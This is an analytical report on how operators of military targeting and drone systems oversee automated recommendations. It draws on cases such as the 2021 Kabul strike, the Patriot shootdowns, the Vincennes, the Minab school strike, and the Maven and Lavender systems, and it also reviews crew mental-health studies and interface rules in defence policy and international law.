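On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a Reaper drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. Drones had followed the car for about eight hours. The driver's stops seemed suspicious to observers, who mistook the containers he loaded for explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers apparently held water.

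Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and found no violation of law. He blamed errors in carrying it out, combined with confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. The video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch. The people directing the strike missed the child, and Said thought a viewer who didn't know what to look for could easily do the same.

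He recommended including someone in the team whose job is to challenge its conclusions, and improving how its members share what they know. Both are changes to procedure more than to the interface, although the challenger would need access to the same video and intelligence as the rest of the team. In December 2021 the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

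Longer observation improved judgement in the laboratory but not in Kabul. Over eight hours of video, the team saw more events that it interpreted to fit its theory, and the image that should have stopped the strike appeared only in the last two minutes.

### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Cummings, who dates these shootdowns to 2004, attributes them to confusing and often incorrect displays, a ten-second limit for vetoing the computer's solution, and inadequate training.

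The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery's display had labelled the aircraft a radar-homing missile because its flight path met the software's broad criteria for one. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery also had poor contact with other units because its own communications equipment had not arrived. Its crew had about a minute to decide, which is longer than Cummings's ten seconds but still little time to check a label without an independent source.

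The board blamed the classification criteria, the rules for firing, the identification equipment and procedures, and training that focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms. In its published findings, the board did not personally blame the Patriot crew.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about Patriot as a whole. It found that the system worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software, and it called for more operator control. It also pointed to a base-rate problem. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, so the radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the software mistook one in a million of those observations for a missile, it would report a few false missiles, a large number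 compared with nine real ones.

These shootdowns are the clearest examples of automation bias among the cases here, because the software mislabelled the aircraft and people acted on the label. But to save the Tornado's crew, the operators would probably have needed both scepticism and some way to check the label.

### Two readings of the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, but the plane was climbing.

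Cummings blames the display of Aegis, the ship's combat system. It did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work this out from successive altitude readings, in their heads or on paper. Kahn and colleagues cite the same event as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. If both accounts are right, Aegis gave the crew the correct answer in a form they could hardly use.

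The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with the ship's recordings, which showed that the aircraft had climbed throughout and sent only a civilian transponder code. But one crew member reported a military code associated with F-14s. He had probably left the system's interrogation window over the airport at Bandar Abbas, where the airliner had taken off, and picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Another crew member then called out that the aircraft was descending.

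Fogarty supports Kahn and colleagues on one point. He concluded that Aegis had worked well and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. But Aegis supplied altitudes and codes, and people had to work out the aircraft's identity. Crew members misread or misreported the data, and the captain acted on what they told him. This differs from distrusting an algorithm, because Fogarty's inquiry does not describe a machine verdict of "airliner" that the crew overruled.

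The inquiry also partly supports Cummings. The captain's large screens did not show altitude, which appeared as a number on small readouts. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended better displays when he reviewed the findings. An arrow marked "climbing" would have let anyone check the false report at a glance. But the small readouts were correct, and anyone who looked at one twice, a few seconds apart, would have seen the number rising.

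Fogarty put more weight on stress and expectation. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, the ship was in a gun battle, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty thought that once the crew had heard about the military code, one member unconsciously distorted the data to fit the story of an attacking fighter, which he called "scenario fulfillment". The commander of a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. The Pentagon did not discipline anyone.

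The display made the error harder to catch, but people had formed the mistaken belief before they needed the altitude to confirm it, so the inquiry does not fully support either reading.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The weapon, the target data, any AI tool and the human checks should be considered separately.

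News organisations that analysed video from the scene identified an American Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school. A Navy photograph in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) shows that US destroyers were firing Tomahawks at Iran that day. In March The New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. The newspaper said officers had set the target's coordinates using outdated intelligence. The school building had once belonged to the base, but a wall had separated the two for years.

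The evidence about AI's role is only circumstantial. Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, a targeting tool that uses AI, extensively in the campaign to bring information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. This does not show that Maven selected the school, ranked it or displayed the outdated record. The reported preliminary findings also did not explain why nobody had caught the old data.

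Old coordinates can mislead planners whether they use paper maps or AI. An interface could have contributed by hiding when the building was last checked, and faster planning could have left less time to look at recent images. To establish either, investigators would need the target's file, the age of each entry as shown to planners, and a log of who reviewed the file and for how long.

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned that AI can shape a decision while leaving a person formally responsible for it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that an approval button alone does not show control. This warning is fair for such systems in general, but it is not evidence about how planners chose the target in Minab.

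### What a better display could have changed

The cases other than Minab are well enough documented to sort their causes into four kinds. Most had several:

| Case | Missing information | Misleading presentation | Lack of time | Expectation or pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nogales, 2006 | Engine readings absent from the main screen | Identical levers with different functions, one tone for every fault | Aircraft already losing height | Pilot in a hurry and new to the type |
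| Watchkeeper, 2018 | None that mattered: the abort was on a screen | Faint alert, convincing video | Six seconds | Report of a touchdown, familiar drift |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Ages and weapons unclear on video | Doubt added to the children, "in case" lost from the request for aircraft | Little: the crew watched for hours | Belief in an attack, eagerness to strike |
| Kabul, 2021 | Who was in or near the courtyard | Little evidence of any | About two minutes after the child appeared | Fear of a second bombing |
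| Patriot, 2003 | No identification reply, poor contact with other units | Aircraft shown as a missile | About a minute for the Tornado | Training to trust the software |
| Vincennes, 1988 | No direct sign of climb or descent | Altitude only on small readouts | Less than four minutes | Gun battle, warning of an attack |

Imagining a different interface, with everything else unchanged, helps to weigh these causes. The case for blaming design is strongest at Nogales, because an interface that blocked the transfer would have kept the engine running whatever the pilot believed. A loud abort alarm might well have saved the Watchkeeper, though crews can miss an alarm during a tense landing. A climb indicator might have saved the airliner if someone had trusted it over a shouted report.

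The Patriot operators needed information that their battery did not have, so a working link to other units would have helped them more than a better display. A display reading "no independent confirmation" would have been more accurate than a missile symbol, but the crew would still have had to decide whether to fire at what could have been either a friendly aircraft or a missile heading for them.

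The Uruzgan and Kabul strikes offer the fewest lessons for designing operators' screens. In both, the people watching had hours of video and interpreted it to fit what they already believed. Showing the ground commander the analysts' original messages might have helped in Uruzgan, where the pilot changed "children" to "possible children" when relaying them, but only if the commander had read the messages and been willing to change his mind.

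Expectation can also make separate sources seem to confirm one another. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which his platoon fired on the wrong position and wounded two fellow Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. If the intercepts had led the soldiers to expect enemies, the three reports were not independent. Ramos took responsibility at once. He opposes letting machines decide to kill in close combat, but thinks software that flags contradictions might have changed the outcome.

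Sometimes operators see the situation correctly but lack the authority to act on what they see. In September 2009 a German officer ordered American jets to bomb two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz. Geographical Imaginations recounts that the pilots saw crowds on their screens and proposed flying low first to scatter them, but the officer overruled them. Estimates of the civilian dead range from 60 to more than 140.

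Blame did not always fall on the nearest operator, although the idea of the moral crumple zone suggests it would. The idea fits Nogales most closely, where the pilot's omission came first in the list of causes. After Uruzgan, the officers who were formally punished worked above or beside the drone crew, partly because the Army had no power over airmen. After Kabul and the Vincennes, nobody was punished. Who is held responsible for a mistake seems to depend at least as much on which organisation investigates as on what the screen showed.

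### Hindsight, secrecy and missing comparisons

Investigators know the outcome, so they notice the warning that mattered among hundreds that did not. One of McHale's team called this the "unfortunate privilege of 20/20 vision". Witnesses also testify with hindsight, and knowing that civilians died gives them a motive to distort their accounts. Several witnesses in the Uruzgan inquiry received formal warnings that investigators suspected them of giving false testimony.

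Much of the evidence that would be most useful for studying interfaces has been withheld. The Pentagon released the transcript of the Uruzgan crew's conversation but not the drone's video or the full chat logs, and it withheld at least 400 other pages. Outsiders can therefore read the argument over whether a figure was a child but cannot see the figure in the video. The Ministry of Defence (2019) removed passages from its published Watchkeeper report to protect relations with allies and a contractor's commercial interests. In the public account of Nogales, the border agency also withheld the conditions under which it was permitted to fly.

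Even a complete file on one accident cannot show how risky a design is. If crews missed an abort alert in nine out of ten crashes, but also in nine out of ten flights that ended safely, missing it did not make a crash more likely. The crashes alone would seem to prove that the alert was bad. The rules for McHale's type of inquiry barred him from considering comparable incidents. Near misses can supply part of the comparison, as the Coast Guard's 2004 engine failure did for Nogales, but only if someone records them and connects them to the later crash.

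Famous cases are not typical. A review of 68 accidents involving US military drones between 2011 and 2014, cited by Lynch and colleagues, classed 38 percent of the causal factors as unsafe acts. Errors of judgement and decision made up 53 percent of those unsafe acts, or about a fifth of all the factors. Most drone accidents also involve no decision about whom to kill.

The largest gap in the published inquiries is decisions that went well. When a crew sees a child, reports it plainly and gets a strike cancelled, there is no damage to investigate and rarely an inquiry. That crew may have used the same screen as the crew in Uruzgan, but the published inquiries don't show how often this happens.

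## Systems in use and the accounts of their operators

Evidence about how systems perform in routine use comes from officials who promote them, journalists whose sources often stay anonymous, researchers who observe or survey units, and operators who choose to speak. Each group has its own reasons for giving a partial account, so it matters who made each claim.

### What Maven Smart System shows its users

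Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for finding and choosing targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on official demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents. Much of its account therefore comes from people who make or buy the system.

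Project Maven's software combines drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on the project, reported that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a boxed object, sees which nearby forces could strike it, and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can rank the options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

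All three criteria concern the attacking force. CSIS writes that the interface also contains information about civilians in the region, but a user comparing options by speed and fuel may have to remember to look for it.

A former chief technology officer of Maven told Manson that language models now also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and find patterns in thousands of detections. Analysts can check a yellow box against the picture, but they have nothing similar to check an interpretation against, as Pfaff noted about predictions of intent.

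Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system and reports that the system can adapt its interface to each user's role and security clearance. This protects secrets, but two people who approve the same target may have seen different evidence.

Targeting also involves more than one approval. According to the trade publication Defense One (2026), intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, such as schools. A weapons specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, planners write the war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target. Maven speeds up at least some of these stages. An analyst who confirms a yellow box early in the process is checking a label, not authorising an attack, but people at later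 stages may treat the confirmed label as settled.

### Two thousand staff and twenty

The best-known claim about Maven comes from Probasco's study, which reports that in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, a targeting cell of about 20 people using the software matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. She interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one exercise. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published her study, repeated the comparison in 2026.

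This finding comes from an exercise in which soldiers fired at practice targets, with no civilians nearby and no enemy trying to deceive them. The comparison includes no error rate for either cell. Probasco writes that the general in charge judged the developers by how efficient targeting became. A smaller team that does the work of 2,000 people may also make as many mistakes as they would, with fewer colleagues to notice them.

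The software's effect on errors depends on what the other 1,980 people did. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said that before such software, staff spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The software probably prevents errors if it replaces people who copied coordinates from one system to another, but it may let errors through if it replaces people who would have asked awkward questions.

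Cukor's figures also show that the time software saves can be used in different ways. Suppose a target takes 100 minutes, 97 for gathering data and 3 for analysis, and software cuts the gathering to 7. With the same interface, an organisation could either spend 93 minutes analysing each target and finish in the same time as before, or keep the analysis at 3 minutes and process ten targets in that time.

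Army leaders have tended to favour making more decisions. Probasco reports that they hoped to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as chosen. If 20 people shared that work equally and one person made each decision, they would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds each if two people had to agree.

### Maven in the war against Iran

CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, ten times what had been possible before. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September that Maven had helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Another Pentagon official said at the conference that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users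 in January to over 100,000.

The first day's total works out at one target every 86 seconds. Staffs prepare target lists long before a war and many people work in parallel, so this rate does not mean that anyone approved a target in 86 seconds. The rate is more worrying for targets that staff added or changed during the fighting, but the Pentagon has not published how many there were.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor (2026) for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the time operators have to review target information is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Feldstein was giving his expert opinion and did not provide a figure. O'Connor also reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings nearly nine months after the strike on the school in Minab.

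### Delta and drones that finish the flight alone

Ukraine's Delta is a shared battlefield map that combines drone video, satellite images and reports from soldiers. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, a connected AI platform called Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People validate the targets and allocate munitions, and Avengers does not fire weapons. Ukrainian officials describe the software as a filter for human judgement. The Cipher Brief asks at what point exhausted analysts are validating targets in name only.

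The time available to check each detection depends on the number of analysts, which Ukraine keeps secret. If 100 analysts each spent 40 hours a week on validation alone, they would have 20 minutes for each of the 12,000 weekly detections, while ten analysts would have two minutes.

Another kind of automation affects the pilots of small attack drones, who steer by watching video from the drone's nose. Jamming often cuts the radio link near the target, when steering matters most. With some newer drones, the pilot marks a target on the video, and software tracks it and flies the drone the rest of the way. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concludes that Ukraine has achieved partial autonomy, mostly in the air, and that human oversight remains critical in decisions to engage.

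This arrangement lets the pilot choose the target but may remove the chance to change it. A Reaper's sensor operator can steer a missile into an empty field after launch. A drone flying its last 500 metres at 20 metres a second takes 25 seconds, and if the link is down, the pilot cannot stop it when a child walks into the street. The software may also lose track of a truck behind trees and follow a different one. But without autonomous guidance, a drone that loses its link to the pilot can crash anywhere. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, has estimated that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A hit here means that the drone reached the object the pilot marked, which may have been the wrong one.

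Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukraine uses loitering munitions (drones that can wait in the air before attacking) that use force without human approval in the final stage. This could describe a drone whose pilot approved the target half a minute earlier or one that found the target itself. The difference matters greatly for responsibility, and press reports do not always make it clear.

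Ukrainian developers are also building interfaces that let one operator manage several robots. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* reports that the developers insist on a human in the loop for lethal targeting, but that battlefield pressure is testing this principle. An operator who marks a target for one drone and immediately turns to the next will not see what happens in those 25 seconds, even if the link holds.

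### Lavender, Gospel and the twenty-second check

The most detailed claims about hasty approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account in +972 Magazine based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000. A separate system, Gospel, recommended buildings and other structures as targets. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person and reviewing dozens a day, and described himself as a stamp of approval. The check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

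According to these officers, commanders permitted this early in the war after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was correct about 90 percent of the time.

The Israeli military disputed the account and denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its directives required analysts to examine every target independently.

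Part of this dispute is about words, since a database that combines several sources into a rating performs sensor fusion in the broad sense, whatever its owner calls it. A directive can also require an independent examination while a unit completes that examination in 20 seconds. The two sides mainly disagree about what analysts did. The software's logs could probably settle that, but Israel has not released them. Six officers cannot speak for every unit, and they may not have known what colleagues checked later in the process. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review that covers both Lavender and Gospel, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) treat such reports as signs of a trend. They caution that without privileged access it is difficult to identify the part such software played in any particular use of force.

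Shereshevsky objects to the wider assumption that officers become rubber stamps, which he says scholars have repeated until it risks becoming conventional wisdom. His own experiment found Israeli personnel warier of software than of human sources. But it measured what individuals preferred when they were free to choose, while the officers in Abraham's account described a standard their commanders had set. Both findings could be correct, because someone who distrusts a machine may still approve its targets in 20 seconds if the unit expects it.

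### Where commanders set the bar

One of Abraham's sources said that the number of people on the list kept changing because it depended on how broadly commanders defined a Hamas operative. When they used a broad definition, the system began to list police officers and civil defence workers.

This setting can matter more than the screen, as an invented example shows. Suppose a strict threshold produces a list of 20,000 names, 95 percent of them correct, so that 1,000 people are on it by mistake. A looser threshold extends the list to 37,000 names and lowers overall accuracy by only five points, to 90 percent, which means 3,700 mistakes. Of the 17,000 added names, 2,700 are mistakes, or about 16 percent, roughly three times the rate on the original list.

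Suppose a better interface lets reviewers catch 30 percent of the wrong names on the longer list. That would be a good result by the standard of the experiments on transparency displays, but 2,590 mistakes would remain. Reviewers would have to catch 73 percent to leave as few mistakes as the strict threshold does. However, the strict threshold also leaves out 14,300 actual militants. Deciding whether to accept that is a commander's job, and the decision is made before a name reaches an analyst's screen.

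The 90 percent figure came from a check of several hundred names, so it describes only the list from which staff drew them. If commanders later loosen the threshold for inclusion, the figure no longer applies, and an analyst who has heard "90 percent" will trust the new names too much.

Abraham's sources also said that in the first weeks of the war, commanders accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant. The military replied that it assessed each strike individually. If the sources are right, an analyst's view of proportionality would have had little effect on most of these strikes, even if the screen clearly showed the civilians nearby.

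### Does pressing "approve" show control?

The US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on these questions, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, on 16 September 2026. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a Ukrainian institute and a university ethics centre, and the witness list included no one from the Pentagon or Palantir.

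Anna Mysyshyn, the witness from the Ukrainian institute, argued that an approval button alone does not show control because, in many scenarios, the person who makes the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation, Oliverio reported. She also doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it caused harm. She said that in Ukraine AI had cut the time taken to make decisions from hours to minutes.

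Her testimony is an expert's argument rather than a measurement, but the logic is sound. Careful reviewers with excellent software would produce a log full of approvals, but so would reviewers who approve everything. Her conditions closely match the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight. Feldstein testified at the same hearing, so his warnings in the press and before Congress count as a single opinion.

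The military's main argument for these systems is speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign against Iran, said that people would always decide what to shoot and when, and that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not name the systems. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, officials value Maven because it lets US forces select targets quickly enough to stop Iran from rebuilding what they destroy. Speed can also protect civilians, since a missile launcher that escapes during a two-hour review may fire at a city.

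Officials and their supporters also argue that the software makes targeting more accurate. This is plausible for some errors. Probasco describes the old process as manual and prone to mistakes, and a single map removes much of the copying between systems. She also reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and that developers worked with them to improve it. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement, but its evidence concerns speed, staff numbers and the volume of targets.

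There is little evidence on harm, and it is not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by Airwars, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. According to the investigation's headline, harm increased. However, the US government loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could also explain an increase around that time.

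Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, takes a position between the two sides. He told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI copying existing procedures can make the same kind of error faster. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides, because without a check nobody can tell whether the tool helps. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

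### Distress among drone crews

Unlike an analyst who approves a name in 20 seconds, drone crews may watch the same person for days, and US Air Force psychologists and medical researchers have studied the effects on their health. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues published two surveys of drone crews in 2014, one on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and one mainly on general distress. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of drone pilots with those of pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan.

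| Study | Sample | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chappelle and colleagues, PTSD | 1,084 drone operators | 4.3% had symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD | 10–18% of military personnel returning from deployment |
| Chappelle and colleagues, distress | 1,094 drone crew members | 10.7% highly distressed, 1.6% with severe PTSD symptoms | Lower than in a 2010 survey of drone crews and among soldiers back from Iraq and Afghanistan |
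| Otto and Webber | 709 drone pilots | 25.0 mental health diagnoses or counselling cases per 1,000 person-years | 15.9 among 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft |

The gap in the last row largely disappears once Otto and Webber adjust for age, experience and earlier mental health problems. The adjusted rate among drone pilots was 1.1 times that of the other pilots (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5). Drone pilots therefore seem to have about the same risk as pilots who fly over the battlefield. This contradicts both the idea that remote killing leaves crews unaffected and the idea that it harms them unusually often.

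The PTSD rates are less certain than the comparison between drone operators and pilots of crewed aircraft. Chappelle and colleagues note that Air Force medical records showed PTSD in fewer than 1 percent of drone operators, against 4.3 percent in their survey. Pilots of both kinds of aircraft have a reason not to report symptoms to a doctor, since they may be taken off flying duty. Underreporting therefore distorts the comparison less than it distorts either rate.

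None of these studies measured moral injury. PTSD checklists cover symptoms such as flashbacks and constant alertness, whereas moral injury involves guilt or shame, and a person can have either without the other. Crews in the distress survey mostly blamed short staffing, extra duties, shift work and long hours. Hiring more people might therefore lower their distress without helping an operator who believes he killed a child.

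Eyal Press reported in The New York Times Magazine in 2018 on a smaller but more relevant survey, in which Air Force researchers asked 141 intelligence analysts and officers in remote combat about their reactions to killing. Three quarters had felt grief, remorse or sadness, many of them for a month or more. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether remote work makes such feelings more common. The feelings are also not symptoms of illness in themselves. Feeling nothing after a strike would be stronger evidence of Cummings's moral buffer.

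### Watching someone for days

Long observation works against that buffer. A fighter pilot may see a target for minutes and then leave, but a drone crew may learn when a man gets up, which children are his and whom he visits. The crew may then watch the missile hit him and stay overhead to count the dead and see relatives collect them. Crew members drive home to their own families at the end of the shift. In Milgram's terms, the crew is far from the victim but can see the suffering, and it watches for much longer than participants did in any laboratory.

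The closeness is one-sided, because the people below do not know that anyone is watching and the crew cannot ask them anything. Familiarity can also harden a crew against a man it has watched burying a bomb, or make it protective of the soldiers he threatens. Crews can still misjudge people after watching them for hours, as the teams in Uruzgan and Kabul both did.

Former crew members disagree with the Air Force about how much the video shows. In Clausen's official account, analysts distinguish a woman with a child from a man with a gun. Heather Linebaugh, a former imagery analyst, wrote in The Guardian in 2013 that the video was often too pixelated to tell a weapon from a shovel. Both accounts may be accurate for different cameras, altitudes and weather conditions.

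Brandon Bryant, a former Predator sensor operator, told Der Spiegel in 2012 that he saw what he took for a child walk around the corner of a building seconds before a missile hit it. He and the pilot asked about the figure in the chat window, and someone they did not know replied that it had been a dog. Bryant did not believe it, and the incident still troubled him years later. Outsiders cannot check his memory of the strike, but his account shows how an interface can leave an operator's doubt unresolved. The chat gave him an answer without a name, a reason or an image he could look at again.

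A system that replaced the video with a list of names and scores might therefore lower operators' distress, because they would no longer see the people on the list. A health survey would record the lower distress as an improvement, although the operators could have lost a reason to hesitate. The Air Force studies cannot show whether this happens, because they covered people who worked with drone video.

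### Ships and rescue teams

In *Human Factors Challenges in Unmanned Ship Operations*, Mikael Wahlström and colleagues (2015) looked to other kinds of remote work for lessons about supervising ships from shore. They expected boredom, information overload, mistakes at shift handovers and the loss of a feel for the vessel. In one of their examples, a moral duty depends on what the screen shows, because a supervisor may have to judge whether people are pirates or need help. Ships' masters have a legal duty to assist people in distress at sea. The crew on a bridge can use binoculars, shout, or turn for a closer look, while a supervisor on shore may have one camera image of several people waving from a boat.

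That supervisor may be responsible for other ships. MUNIN, a European research project that ended in 2015, planned for one person on shore to monitor six ships. This seems manageable in open water, where a ship can go for hours without attention, but an encounter with a boat in trouble could occupy the supervisor completely. Most of this evidence comes from simulators, reviews and plans, because few ships have yet sailed without a crew.

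Field studies of rescue robots are older but involve people doing the job. For *Moonlight in Miami* (2004), Jennifer Burke and colleagues observed operators of small ground robots during a 16-hour exercise in a simulated collapsed building. The operators spent more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than steering it. They had trouble relating the robot's view to their understanding of the site, and made up for this by talking to team members who were there. No display supplied this information, and a remote operator working alone would not have had it.

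Drone teams also needed more people than one would expect from the technology. Kevin Pratt and colleagues (2009) studied 32 flights by a small uncrewed helicopter that inspected buildings damaged by Hurricane Katrina, and concluded that one aircraft needed three operators. Drones have since become much better at holding their position and avoiding obstacles, so fewer people may now be enough to fly one, but it is less clear that fewer are enough to interpret its images. Longo discusses commanders who supervise whole swarms, with one person responsible for many drones rather than several people for one.

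### What outsiders cannot count

Officials have published how many targets US forces struck in Iran and how many people use Maven, but not how many recommendations reviewers rejected, how long the reviews took, or how many rejected targets later turned out to be real. Even the rejection rate would be hard to interpret alone, because a rate of 2 percent could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewers are inattentive.

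Secrecy also affects who speaks publicly. Serving officers need permission to do so, and those who get it tend to describe successes. Those who talk to journalists after leaving tend to have a grievance or a troubled conscience. Crews who found the work tolerable, or who stopped a bad strike by speaking up, have little reason to contact a reporter and may break the law if they do.

The surveys have a similar gap, because only about half of the crews invited to take the distress survey answered it. The true rate of high distress would be about 16 percent instead of 10.7 if those who did not answer were twice as likely to be highly distressed as those who did, and about 5 percent if none of them were. Neither estimate would include people who had already left the service because of distress.

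Some of the missing facts may not exist even in classified files. If a military does not investigate who died in a strike, the failure Lewis warns about, it has no record of whether the label on the screen was right.

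## Rules for interfaces and design methods meant to satisfy them

Rules on military AI cover human judgement at length but contain very little about interface design. The most specific requirements for weapons are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

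These three interface requirements concern the machine, not the people it is aimed at. A screen could meet all three by showing that the sensor and link work and the weapon is armed, yet still mark a person with a red icon without showing that the icon is based on a ten-minute-old report.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, but the government had published no new version by late September, according to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees a gap in the existing rules because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters for interfaces because it determines which systems the rules cover. Puscas points out that a weapon that finds and classifies a target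 by machine learning but leaves the decision to a person is not autonomous as such. The directive covers it as semi-autonomous. Maven is harder to classify because it passes targets to many different weapons.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is an American initiative that more than fifty states have endorsed. It covers decision support as well as weapons but has no legal force. Endorsing states agree to train users to make "context-informed judgments" and to reduce the risk of automation bias. They also agree to use design procedures and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by" their own defence personnel. The declaration mostly relies on training to prevent errors that a better display might also prevent.

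The European Union's AI Act (2024) is more demanding. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

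Many civil drones are also exempt from the oversight duties. The Act leaves their remote-control equipment to aviation law, where later rules must take the Act's requirements into account, and it treats marine equipment similarly. Software that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services counts as high-risk, so a rescue team's ranking program could have to meet Article 14 while the drone's control station does not. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

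### The UN text in 2026

A UN Group of Governmental Experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also recommended that states mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" and provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", but it set no other requirements for interfaces.

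Later drafts had more substance. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised a July version that required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It urged states to keep the practical measures for human control in full detail. It also regretted that the group had dropped a rule limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ICRC's example of an object outside that limit is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. Unlike a tank, the bus can stop being a military object, so the label "military transport" goes out of date, and an operator can't tell unless the screen shows when someone last checked.

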